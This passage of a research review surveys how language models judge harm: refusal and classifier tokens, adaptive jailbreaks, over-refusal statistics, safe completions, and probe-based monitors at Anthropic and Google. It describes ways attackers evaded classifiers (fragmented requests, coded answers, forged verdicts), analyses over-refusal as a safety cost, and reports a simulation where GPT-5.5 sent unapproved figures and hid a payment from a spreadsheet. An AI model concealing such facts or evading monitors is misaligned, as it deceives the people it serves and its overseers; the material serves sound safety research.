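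Let S(a) be the success rate of attack a against a given defence, and let B be the most that an attacker can spend. A test with one fixed attack a₀ measures

ASR_fixed = S(a₀),

while a determined attacker can choose the best attack available:

ASR_adapted(B) = max S(a), over all attacks a that cost no more than B.

If the fixed attack a₀ is within the attacker's limits, the adapted success rate can't be lower than the fixed rate, but it can be much higher. If a fixed attack succeeds 20% of the time, we know the defence fails at least that often, but if it never succeeds, we learn almost nothing about other attacks.

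One of Li and Kim's experiments unintentionally illustrates this. They took jailbreaks that had been automatically optimised against the official Llama 2 chat model and tried them on other models. The jailbreaks succeeded 61.3% of the time on the official model, but only 13.1% of the time on a version fine-tuned without the classifier token. That version had no special defence, and nearly all prefill attacks succeeded against it. It probably looked robust to the optimised jailbreaks because they had been made for another model. The classifier token's ASR of 0.8% on the same test is therefore hard to interpret, and the version with added preference training also scored 0.8%.

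Li and Kim also argue that rechecking defeats optimised suffixes in principle, since the verdict keeps changing while the suffix stays the same. But the suffixes in their test were optimised only to produce a harmful response, not to fool the classifier as well. Their argument doesn't rule out that an attacker who included the classifier in the optimisation might do better.

Other defences have failed when attackers adapted to them. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Nasr and colleagues tailored attacks to each of 12 recent defences and broke them more than 90% of the time. The papers that introduced those defences had reported failure rates close to zero.

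The next table gives the conditions under which researchers tested six explicit designs.

| Design | Model size (parameters) | Adapted attacks? | Who judged the responses | Harmless prompts tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal token | 8 billion | No jailbreaks at all | Llama 3.1 70B | Yes, including 379 that resemble requests to refuse |
| Red flag token | About 3 to 7 billion | Optimised to make the model comply, not to avoid the flag | GPT-4o for refusals, a threshold for flags | Yes, 159 |
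| Classifier token | 7 billion | Some optimised to make a model comply, none to fool the classifier | Llama Guard 3, then GPT-4 for the responses it flagged | No |
| Safety bit | 1 billion | No, four fixed templates | Not named | Yes, 250 from XSTest |
| Deliberative alignment (o1) | Undisclosed | Not in the benchmark tests | An automatic grader | Yes, including XSTest |
| Draft and check | 7 to 8 billion | Yes, one with a forged verdict | Llama Guard 3, with a second classifier as a check | Yes, including XSTest |

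The main tests of SafeSwitch, PreSafe and R1-ACT also used published sets of prompts, on models of at most 14 billion parameters. The results also depend on the judges used to score responses. Li and Kim added GPT-4 as a judge because Llama Guard 3 sometimes flagged safe responses for containing sensitive words. *Refusal Tokens* compared its judge with human labels on 150 responses and found about 91% agreement, enough to detect large differences but not small ones.

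Only the draft-and-check design was tested against an attack that forged its verdict, which roughly doubled the attack success rate on one class of jailbreak. Even with the forged verdict, the model resisted much better than the refusal-trained version did without it. In Pathmanathan and Huang's tests, deliberative alignment also substantially protected a 7-billion-parameter student model against an attack that adapts to the model's replies, though it helped a smaller model much less. Written reasoning can therefore keep some of its benefit against an adaptive attacker. However, *Strong but Brittle* (2025) reports that simple attacks on reasoning-based safeguards succeeded more than 90% of the time on four families of reasoning models, and calls such safeguards necessary but not sufficient.

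### When the model has to infer the harmful aim

A fixed attack can still expose a serious gap. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models harmful aims in two forms. In one, a sentence somewhere in the context stated the whole aim. In the other, the context contained only fragments, which the model had to combine to see what the user wanted. The final question was neutral in both.

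The researchers surrounded 100 AdvBench requests with up to 64,000 tokens of text from books. A judge model scored each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning the response fulfilled the harmful aim, counted as unsafe. "Safe" responses therefore include incomplete or partly harmful answers as well as refusals.

With no added text, all responses to stated aims were safe, and 95% were still safe with 64,000 tokens added. For inferred aims, an average of 55% of responses were safe with no added text and 42% with 64,000 tokens. In the longest contexts, GPT-5.2 responded safely to 78% of inferred aims and Gemini 3 Flash to 6%. GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with deliberative alignment, responded safely to 99% of stated aims and 48% of inferred ones.

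The models could evidently put the fragments together. Fu and colleagues made harmless versions of the same puzzles, and GPT-OSS-20B worked out the aim in 95% to 100% of them at every length. But when the aim was harmful, the model often didn't judge it as it would have judged a plain request.

More reasoning made responses safer. In the longest contexts, GPT-OSS-120B responded safely to 12% of inferred aims at low reasoning effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high. Traces from GPT-OSS-20B suggest that more reasoning helps partly because the model recognises the harm more often. With 16,000 tokens of context and low effort, 72.7% of its responses were unsafe and the model's trace showed no recognition of the harm. In another 20.3%, the model gave a warning but still complied. At high effort, these shares fell to 13.0% and 10.0%.

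This differs from the small overall effect of reasoning that Ri and colleagues found on ordinary prompts. A model can judge a request that states its aim before writing anything, but if the aim is hidden in fragments, the model has to work it out first, so written reasoning can help more. The failures also differ from the self-jailbreaks that Mao and colleagues studied, where in most traces the model recognised the harm and then argued it away.

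Fu and colleagues then tested two kinds of safety training for reasoning models, the policy-based STAR-1 and SafePATH, on a distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters. Both raised the share of safe responses from 72.0% to 100% when the user's aim was stated. When the aim had to be inferred, the share rose from 34.2% to 82.3% with SafePATH but only to 55.0% with STAR-1. The two methods also raised refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 1.6% to 41.2% and 36.4%.

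Much of the improvement on inferred aims may therefore come from greater caution. If we treat the inferred aims and the harmless XSTest prompts as one test, d′, which measures how well a model separates the two, is about 1.7 for the original model, 1.2 with SafePATH and 0.5 with STAR-1. This comparison is rough and favours the original model, because its botched answers count as safe, but it gives no sign that either method made the model better at recognising an inferred aim.

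These results are evidence against judging only the wording of a request. A design that judges the response, such as Answer-Then-Check, might do better, but Fu and colleagues did not test one.

### Measuring resistance by the attacker's effort

ASR also doesn't measure how much effort an attack took. Ehghaghi and colleagues give the example of one model that complies with a harmful request on the first attempt and another that complies on the tenth. If the test allows ten attempts, both have an ASR of 100%, although the second is much harder to break.

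They propose measuring effort by the number of arithmetic operations an attack requires. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about 2NL operations, and computing the gradients that some attacks need takes about another 4NL. The total covers every attempt, including the operations used by any model that helps write the attack or judge the result. Plotting the share of requests the attack has broken against the number of operations used gives a curve. One summary of the curve is the average number of operations at which this share first reaches 50%.

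The researchers drew such curves for ten models, with up to ten attempts per request from the HarmBench test set. They used three classes of attack: prompts made from fixed templates, prompts that another model rewrites after each failure, and strings optimised with gradients. The safety-trained Qwen3 model that had become weaker against optimised strings was somewhat stronger against the other two classes. The compute needed to break half the requests rose from 31.3 to 44.8 trillion operations for rewritten prompts, and from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion for templates. The template attack's final ASR hardly changed (86% and 83%), so comparing only final ASRs would have missed most of this small gain.

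Resistance also varied by type of harm. To jailbreak the safety-trained model, an attacker had to spend about five times as much for harassment, the most resistant category, as for cybercrime, the least resistant. The researchers suspect that the training data covered some categories better than others. A developer who worries mainly about cybercrime would miss this difference by looking only at an average over all categories.

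Explicit judgments could also look better or worse than refusal training depending on the training stage and data of the refusal-trained model used for comparison. Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, is available after each stage of its training. Template attacks succeeded on 50% of requests after supervised fine-tuning, 67% after preference training and 90% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. In Li and Kim's experiments, by contrast, preference training on safety data made the model much more robust.

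The cost of an attack can also be a misleading measure of resistance, because it depends on how expensive the model is to run. Breaking half the requests with optimised strings cost 20 times as much on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as on one with 0.5 billion. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, which makes each attempt far more expensive, so most of the increase reflects the model's size. Long reasoning traces in explicit designs would have a similar effect, because the extra tokens raise the attacker's cost even if the attack succeeds after the same number of attempts.

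None of the ten models produces an explicit verdict, and Ehghaghi and colleagues did not adapt their attacks to any defence. Researchers could still use their method to compare models with and without explicit verdicts. They would train two versions of one model on the same data, only one of which gives a verdict, and set both to refuse the same share of harmless requests. An attacker who knew how each version worked would then attack both with the same budget.

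## Do explicit judgments refuse more harmless requests?

Models that judge harm explicitly often refuse more harmless requests, but not always. With its safety bit set automatically, Feng and colleagues' model answered only a third of the safe XSTest prompts, and PreSafe refused up to 13.8% of everyday requests. But Cao and colleagues' Llama model answered more of the safe XSTest prompts after it learned to check its draft answer. The effect depends on how well the judgment separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and on the threshold for refusal.

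### One million requests

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and refuses 95% of the harmful ones, or 950. If it also refuses 10% of the 999,000 harmless requests, it makes 99,900 wrongful refusals, and more than 99% of all its refusals are mistakes. If it refuses only 0.1% of the harmless requests, the wrongful refusals fall to 999, about as many as the correct ones.

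Let π be the share of requests that are harmful, H the share of harmful requests refused and F the share of harmless requests refused. The share of refusals that are correct is then

πH / [πH + (1 − π)F].

When π is small, this share depends mostly on F. Raising H from 95% to 100% would stop 50 more harmful requests, while each 0.1 percentage point increase in F would deny an answer to 999 more people. Whether the higher H justifies a higher F depends on how much damage those 50 requests could do.

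An operator can lower F by raising the threshold, but the system then stops fewer harmful requests. The chatbot that refuses 10% of harmless requests has a d′ (the signal detection measure of sensitivity) of about 2.9. If the operator raises the threshold until F is 0.1% and d′ stays the same, the chatbot stops only about 435 harmful requests instead of 950. To stop 950 at that F, it would need a d′ of about 4.7, so it would have to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones much better.

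A design with a readable score, such as a refusal token, makes the threshold easier to move but doesn't by itself raise d′. Spelling out the rules may not raise it either. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested system prompts at three levels of clarity: vague, with explicit conditions, and with a default for uncertain cases. The average c fell from 0.51 to 0.44 and then to 0.36, so the models refused more readily, but d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

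Over-refusal rates from benchmarks can't be used directly in this calculation, because the benchmarks consist largely of harmless requests that look dangerous, and such requests are presumably a small part of ordinary use. A model could refuse 40% of them and still refuse very few harmless requests overall.

### Nine safety methods on four reasoning models

The broadest comparison comes from Ri and colleagues, who also tested nine safety methods on their four reasoning models, using the same harmful and benign prompts. Three of the methods add text to the reasoning trace and need no training:

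- SafePath-ZS opens the trace with a short sentence about thinking of safety.
- PSR pauses every 32 tokens to ask the model whether its text is harmful, and discards the latest passage if the model says yes.
- SafeRemind inserts a question about potential harm when the model's uncertainty about the next token drops sharply.

The other six change the model's weights. STAR-1 teaches reasoning over a safety policy, and R1-ACT teaches a one-sentence harm assessment. SafeKey extends STAR-1 with two training targets, one of them an auxiliary head that classifies safety. ThinkSafe trains a model on its own safety reasoning. STAIR uses preference training on structured safety reasoning, and RAPO uses reinforcement learning to match the amount of safety reasoning to the risk.

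Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate (ASR) and then the over-refusal rate, both in percent. ASR here counts any response other than a refusal to a harmful prompt as a successful attack.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 / 6.0 | 47.3 / 38.5 | 26.5 / 44.9 |
| PSR | 86.9 / 6.1 | 32.7 / 70.6 | 29.8 / 42.7 |
| SafeRemind | 80.8 / 11.0 | 33.3 / 70.4 | 21.3 / 49.2 |
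| SafePath-ZS | 68.2 / 13.5 | 31.9 / 71.9 | 22.5 / 48.8 |
| STAR-1 | 41.0 / 45.5 | 35.8 / 45.3 | 71.7 / 14.8 |
| SafeKey | 56.3 / 28.0 | 52.7 / 33.5 | 71.0 / 19.4 |
| R1-ACT | 57.0 / 37.8 | 53.5 / 39.2 | 54.6 / 46.7 |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9 / 44.6 | 40.8 / 40.8 | 18.8 / 52.3 |
| RAPO | 34.7 / 35.0 | 55.4 / 53.4 | 44.0 / 67.5 |
| STAIR | 53.8 / 45.3 | 47.5 / 38.8 | 26.4 / 68.6 |

On the fourth model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, all nine methods raised over-refusal, from 21.2% to between 27.7% and 49.9%.

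No method lowered both over-refusal and attack success rate (ASR) on any model. Over-refusal rose in 32 of the 36 combinations of method and model, though by less than a percentage point in three of them. It fell with STAR-1, SafeKey and PSR on GPT-OSS-20B and with SafeKey on Phi-4-Reasoning, and ASR rose in all four cases. With STAR-1, GPT-OSS-20B refused far fewer benign prompts but complied with 71.7% of the harmful ones, up from 26.5%.

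Ri and colleagues conclude that the methods generally move a model along the trade-off between the two rates. ThinkSafe mostly had this effect on Qwen3-8B. ASR fell from 86.9% to 30.9% while over-refusal rose from 6.0% to 44.6%, and c dropped from about 1.3 to −0.2. But d′ also rose a little, from 0.4 to 0.6. A model can get better at separating harmful from harmless prompts and still refuse more of both, so a method's failure to lower both rates doesn't prove that the model's judgment stayed the same.

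RAPO shows this more clearly. On Olmo-3-7B-Think, it cut the attack success rate from 70.6% to 17.7% and raised over-refusal to 49.9%, which increased d′ from about 0.3 to 0.9. On Qwen3-8B, d′ rose from 0.4 to 0.8. But the other two models refused benign prompts more often than harmful ones after RAPO, so their d′ was below zero. These values are rough because the harmful and benign prompts come from different benchmarks, and they are low partly because the researchers chose difficult prompts.

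R1-ACT trains models to give an explicit verdict, yet it raised over-refusal on all four models and attack success rate on every model except Qwen3-8B. After the training, GPT-OSS-20B refused 45.4% of the harmful prompts and 46.7% of the benign ones, so its refusals barely depended on whether a prompt was harmful.

The R1-ACT paper by In and colleagues had reported large falls in ASR, but on distilled DeepSeek models that complied with most harmful requests before the training. GPT-OSS-20B had already been trained with OpenAI's deliberative alignment, and further training on about a thousand short examples written by other models may have overwritten part of it. Some indirect evidence supports this. STAR-1 and SafeKey, which also use text from other models, weakened the refusal signal at the first token of the trace, lowering the probe's AUROC by 0.11 on average, while ThinkSafe and STAIR,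 which use the model's own text, preserved the signal.

### Plain refusals can be worse

All nine methods involve some form of safety reasoning, so the comparison can't show whether plain refusal training would have caused fewer wrongful refusals. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) includes such a baseline, DirectRefusal, which teaches refusals without any reasoning. In the paper's own method, the researchers tell the model that a request is harmful and that it should refuse, then record its reasoning and response. They use a guard model to remove unsafe results and fine-tune the model on the rest without the added instruction. They collect responses to harmless requests in the same way, but with no instruction.

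The table gives results for two small Qwen3 models. The middle column averages three sets of harmful requests.

| Model and training | Harmful responses (%) | Safe XSTest prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, no safety training added | 62.6 | 5.2 |
| 0.6B, plain refusals | 30.7 | 83.6 |
| 0.6B, ThinkSafe | 37.4 | 6.4 |
| 1.7B, no safety training added | 46.6 | 1.2 |
| 1.7B, plain refusals | 26.7 | 61.6 |
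| 1.7B, ThinkSafe | 22.5 | 2.0 |

On the larger of these models, ThinkSafe was safer than plain refusal training and led to far fewer wrongful refusals. Plain refusal training did less damage as the models grew, but a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way still refused 32.0% of the safe prompts. The written reasoning may not explain the difference, because Lee and colleagues kept each baseline's original training settings. Adding just 100 harmless examples greatly reduced over-refusal in experiments by In and colleagues.

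ThinkSafe's 2.0% here is far below the 44.6% that Ri and colleagues measured. Ri and colleagues trained a larger model for one pass over the data instead of three, but much of the gap probably comes from the test prompts. GPT-OSS-20B refused more than half of the OR-Bench prompts with no safety method added, but only 7.9% of the safe XSTest prompts. A method that rarely refuses safe prompts on XSTest may therefore still refuse many requests that are harder to recognise as harmless.

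A model can also wrongly comply after assessing a request in writing. *When Does Chain of Thought Improve Safety* (2026) reports that when the model assessed the request in its reasoning but treated the decision as straightforward, the outcome was correct for 97% of benign prompts but only 61% of harmful ones.

### Reasoning and rare false alarms

In the example of a million requests, a false-alarm rate of even 1% would mean almost 10,000 wrongful refusals. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning helps a classifier when the false-alarm rate has to be very low. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to label requests and responses safe or unsafe, and ran it on nine datasets with and without written reasoning before the label. They scored each item by the probability of the word "Unsafe" relative to "Safe".

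| Measure | Without reasoning (%) | With reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 76.9 | 80.6 |
| Harm caught with 5% false alarms | 62.6 | 46.0 |
| Harm caught with 3% false alarms | 54.8 | 32.2 |
| Harm caught with 1% false alarms | 40.0 | 13.8 |
| Harm caught with 0.1% false alarms | 19.8 | 3.7 |

Reasoning raised accuracy, but at the default threshold the reasoning classifier wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe texts. When the researchers raised the threshold to allow only 1% false alarms, the classifier caught almost two-thirds less harm with reasoning than without it. At that rate, each version would wrongly flag 9,990 harmless requests out of the million. The version without reasoning would catch 400 of the 1,000 harmful requests, compared with 138 for the version with reasoning.

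The cause is that reasoning makes the classifier overconfident. Without reasoning, many scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and the classifier's mistakes tended to have moderate scores. With reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when the classifier was wrong. Chegini and colleagues tracked this change by stopping the reasoning after each token and recording the score. For one harmless request, an untuned Llama model's probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned.

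Suppose a test contains 1,000 harmless requests, so a 1% limit allows ten false alarms. If the model gives 20 of these requests a score of 0.999 after reasoning, the threshold must rise above 0.999 to stay within the limit. Every harmful request that scored 0.99 then gets through.

The gain in accuracy may be partly due to the threshold. On the OpenAI Moderation dataset, the fine-tuned classifier's accuracy was 66.6% without reasoning and 81.4% with it. Yet its AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was higher without reasoning (0.950 against 0.921). The version without reasoning ranked the texts slightly better, but 0.5 was a poor threshold for its scores. Averaged over all nine datasets, AUROC was also higher without reasoning (0.884 against 0.855).

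The pattern has exceptions. A distilled DeepSeek-R1 model was slightly less accurate with reasoning (80.2%) than without it (81.9%). When QwQ-32B checked answers about COVID-19 against a reference text, reasoning raised the share of errors it caught at a 1% false alarm rate from 26.6% to 70.6%. With reasoning, the model already raised few false alarms on that task.

Asking the model how sure it is works worse than reading the token probability. At a 1% false alarm rate, QwQ-32B's stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, caught 15.5% of the harm with reasoning and 10.0% without. The token scores caught 16.8% with reasoning and 30.6% without. The researchers suggest that models state only a limited set of values, which makes it hard to set a strict threshold precisely.

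Averaging the scores produced with and without reasoning recovers much of the detection that reasoning loses. With Qwen2.5-32B, the average caught 33.0% of the harm at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 24.1% with reasoning and 36.1% without. It also had the highest accuracy of the three, at 82.2%. Averaging still requires the extra computation for reasoning, though.

These experiments used classifiers, not chat models deciding whether to answer. But a chat model that reasons about a request and then emits a refusal token would be doing much the same task, and the probability of that token might give an operator little room to adjust the refusal threshold. A strict threshold could work better on a score computed before any reasoning, for example by an auxiliary head.

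### Judging the answer instead of the request

So far, every error has been either refusing a request the model should have answered or answering one it should have refused. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI argue that the problem is the choice between refusing and complying itself. Many requests in biology or computer security are dual-use, meaning that the same question could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose. A general answer may be safe where detailed instructions are not, but a model that must either comply fully or refuse can't give only the general answer.

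OpenAI's alternative is safe-completion training, which gave GPT-5 a combined reward for helpfulness and safety. Responses with minor violations can receive intermediate safety scores. A response can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and suggesting safer alternatives. OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour, which is now based on whether the response would make a harmful act substantially easier rather than whether the user is seeking advice on wrongdoing. For example, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves operate, but it should still refuse if the user openly states an intent to do harm.

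The researchers trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They tested both versions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and a reasoning model graded the responses. Compared with refusal training, safe-completion training made responses to dual-use prompts safer and slightly more helpful. Safety stayed about the same on benign and malicious prompts, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Of the released models, GPT-5 gave safe responses more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones, but the two models differ in many ways besides safety training.

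The new models' unsafe responses tended to be less harmful. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, also preferred the safe-completion model when comparing the two controlled versions. They rated 90% of its responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model more helpful 30% of the time.

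This is better evidence about dual-use requests than about over-refusal, because the paper reports helpfulness scores, not the share of harmless requests refused. In the controlled experiment, helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. A bare refusal scores 1 and a response that offers suitable alternatives scores up to 3, so much of that gain probably reflects more considerate refusals.

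A safe completion can also be a milder form of wrongful refusal. When asked about igniting a pyrotechnic, GPT-5 declined to give the technical details and offered general guidance and a checklist for suppliers. A licensed professional would still have to find the details elsewhere. A benchmark that counts only outright refusals could miss this problem. On harmful prompts, Ri and colleagues' measure of ASR could overstate how often safe completions fail, since it would probably count a harmless partial answer as compliance.

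### More than two verdicts

An explicit verdict on a request can have more than two values, so safe completions are a good argument only against yes-or-no verdicts. In the first training stage of OpenAI's own method, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a safe completion that stays general, and a refusal that points to alternatives. That choice is a judgment with three categories, even though the later reward scores only the response.

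The extra category is useful because the right response depends on how likely harm is. Suppose that p is the probability that a request comes from someone with harmful aims, and that the possible outcomes have these invented costs:

| Response | Cost if the user is harmful | Cost if the user is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 100 | 0 |
| General answer | 10 | 0.3 |
| Refusal | 0 | 1 |

If p is the probability that a request has harmful intent, the expected loss is 100p for a full answer, 10p + 0.3(1 − p) for a general one and 1 − p for a refusal. A full answer is best when p is below about 0.3%, a general answer between 0.3% and 6.5%, and a refusal above that. If the system can only answer fully or refuse, it should refuse when p is above about 1%. It would then refuse a request with a 3% chance of harmful intent, for an expected loss of 0.97, although a general answer would reduce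 that to 0.59.

A more useful verdict would estimate the severity of harm as well as its likelihood, because severity varies with the subject. A biology question might be very unlikely to have harmful intent, but the consequences would be enormous if the answer helped someone make a weapon. The verdict would also cover the proposed answer as well as the request. Cao and colleagues' model already judges a draft of its answer, but it mostly uses the result to decide whether to answer or refuse.

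Another reasonable option is to keep the refusal boundary and change only the content of refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model to explain its refusals and offer constructive alternatives, instead of replacing refusal with other safe content. This would suit requests that the model has good reason to refuse. A user whose harmless request was refused would get a more useful reply, but the model would still have misjudged the request.

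Finer-grained verdicts are harder to get right. A graded score has to distinguish a 3% risk from a 10% risk, but the scores Chegini and colleagues obtained after reasoning were mostly close to 0 or 1. Categories also cause disagreement. Gupta and Tanwisuth sorted responses into six categories, including clarifying questions and limited safe help, and had one person check 105 of the automatic labels. That person agreed with 68.6%, and most of the disagreements involved limited safe help, the category closest to a safe completion.

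## What can an overseer learn from the judgment?

An overseer may be a safety team investigating a complaint, or a program that checks responses before users see them. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A harm verdict can be part of that evidence only if it has some connection to what the model does.

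### Three tests of a verdict

A verdict is good evidence if it predicts the model's behaviour, if changing it changes that behaviour, and if it covers the harms that matter.

To test prediction, an overseer compares how often the model refuses after each verdict. In *Refusal Tokens*, the model refused after 97% of its refuse tokens and after 14% of its respond tokens. Something else could have caused both the verdict and the refusal, however, so the second test sets the verdict v by hand and measures the difference:

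E = P(refusal | v set to harmful) − P(refusal | v set to harmless).

E for the safety bit was 61 percentage points on the unsafe XSTest prompts. For the third test, the overseer counts missed harms separately for each kind of harm and each way of presenting it, because the average can be good even when results for one kind or presentation are poor.

| Design | Predicts behaviour? | Changing it changes behaviour? | Harms it may miss |
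|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal token | Mostly | Partly | Harm that appears only in the response |
| Red flag token | Marks harmful text, not refusals | Only if the provider filters the output | Text that keeps the token's probability low |
| Classifier token | Yes, since the system inserts a refusal | Yes, for the same reason | Possibly harm spread over more text than it rereads |
| Safety bit | Always when 0, less reliably when 1 | Yes towards refusal, partly towards compliance | Harm that appears only in the response |
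| ShieldHead | Scores text, not refusals | Only if an operator adds a rule | Kinds of harm absent from its training data |
| SafeSwitch | Mostly | Yes, by switching the output head | Subjects the probe doesn't treat as sensitive |
| PreSafe | No verdict in use | No verdict in use | Cannot be checked from a verdict |
| Written reasoning | Usually | Sometimes | Aims the model has to infer |

None of the designs clearly passes all three tests. The safety bit does well on the second test, but it was wrong about most of the harmless XSTest prompts. Written reasoning gives an overseer the most to read but is the hardest to test. Refusal is often predictable before the model has written any reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports that a trace can leave out things that influenced the answer.

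### What a log of verdicts would show

Suppose two chatbots each help with 20 out of 100 harmful requests. The first judged those 20 requests harmless and refused the other 80. The second judged all 100 harmful and helped with 20 of them anyway. Their attack success rates are identical, but a log of verdicts would show that they fail for different reasons:

P(help) = P(missed) × P(help | missed) + P(recognised) × P(help | recognised).

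The first chatbot needs a better judgment, perhaps from new training data or a lower threshold. Neither change would help the second chatbot, whose judgment is already right. Its developers would have to tie its answer more closely to that judgment, for example by forcing a refusal.

Both failures occur in practice. Fu and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B on requests with hidden aims, and when it responded unsafely at low reasoning effort, it had mostly missed the harm. In the self-jailbreaks that Mao and colleagues studied, DeepSeek-R1 had mostly recognised the harm. Both findings depend on how accurately and completely the reasoning traces describe the models' judgments.

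*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for models that act as agents, and points out that the two failures need different safeguards. In one of the paper's simulations, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing a startup. It sent 11 investors a payout figure that the company's lawyer had not approved. It then left a $35,000 payment to the founder out of a draft reply to one investor, and removed that payment from a spreadsheet. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite the board minutes.

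GPT-5.5 never wrote that it was helping to conceal fraud. In another run of the same scenario, it identified the misleading figure and refused to send the notice, so it was able to recognise the problem, but it may not have done so in the first run. Logging a harm score at each step would help an overseer tell. A score that stayed low until the request about the minutes would suggest that the model had missed the harm, while a high score before the spreadsheet edit would suggest that it had recognised the harm and continued.

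An auditor can't make this diagnosis from the log alone. Someone has to decide independently which requests were harmful, or the auditor won't find the ones the verdict missed. The log should also include the score and the threshold, because a request that scored 0.49 against a threshold of 0.5 needs a different fix from one that scored 0.01. If a separate guard model produced the score and flagged a request that the chatbot answered, the log shows that the guard model detected harm, but not whether the chatbot did.

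### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

Companies that deploy large models have mostly turned to verdicts that a separate program reads. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Anthropic. It screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and is named after the written constitution that guides how its training data is generated.

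Anthropic's previous system had one classifier for requests and another for responses. Attackers could evade the request classifier by breaking a request into scattered fragments, and the response classifier by having the model answer in coded language that looked harmless without the request. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the request while the model writes. The new classifier was harder to evade but required 50% more computation.

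To reduce computation, the researchers run a linear probe first. It reads the hidden states that the protected model already computes at every layer. For a 27-billion-parameter model, they estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

The training data label whole exchanges, but the probe has to produce a score at every token. Xuan and colleagues had the same problem with ShieldHead and corrected the token labels. Cunningham and colleagues instead change how much each token counts. They average the probe's raw scores over the latest 16 tokens to get z̄ₜ, then weight the loss at token t by

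wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₖ exp(z̄ₖ / τ),

where τ is 1 in their experiments. Tokens that look harmless get almost no weight. The probe can therefore give a low score to the innocent opening of an exchange that later turns harmful, without paying a penalty for it. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight, which discourages false alarms.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks by human testers, the attack success rate against the probe was about 1.4% at a threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, so it isn't an ideal final judge. In the finished system, a high probe score sends the exchange to a stronger classifier, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores:

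z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic for a month. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic for a second check, and the system flagged 0.05%. In a million requests, that would be about 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals.

The next table compares the four systems. Testers tried to get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got more than five answers with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

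| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and response classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050 |

The reduction in compute is the most certain of these results. The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone. The evidence for better robustness is that testers found only one vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts and 1,700 hours. If the final system were as vulnerable as the oldest one, they would have expected to find 3.7, and would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two systems before it. The paper reports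 a larger drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% is the rate an earlier paper reported for the original classifiers.

No tester found an attack on the final system that answered all eight questions in that much detail. Bounty testers didn't find one for the previous two-stage system either, but experts outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Google's probes for Gemini

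*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tests probes on requests for help with cyberattacks. Harm is hard to judge in these requests because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers. The probes used Gemini 2.5 Flash's hidden states for the user's input only, and the results informed the probes that Google has since deployed.

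A simple probe scores each token and takes the average. In a prompt of almost a million tokens, one harmful request hardly changes that average. The researchers' preferred probe averages over windows of only 10 tokens and keeps the highest result:

score = maxₜ [Σ αⱼ vⱼ / Σ αⱼ], summing over the 10 tokens j that end at t.

Here vⱼ is the harm score of token j, and αⱼ is a learned weight for its importance. The full probe combines ten such sets of weights. It was trained only on shorter prompts, which avoided training directly on long ones at 22 times the cost.

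The table shows errors in percent for both probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash when prompted to act as a classifier.

| Test prompts | Simple probe | Windowed probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| **Missed attacks** | | | |
| Direct requests | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
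| Requests inside long prompts | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Conversations that turn harmful | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
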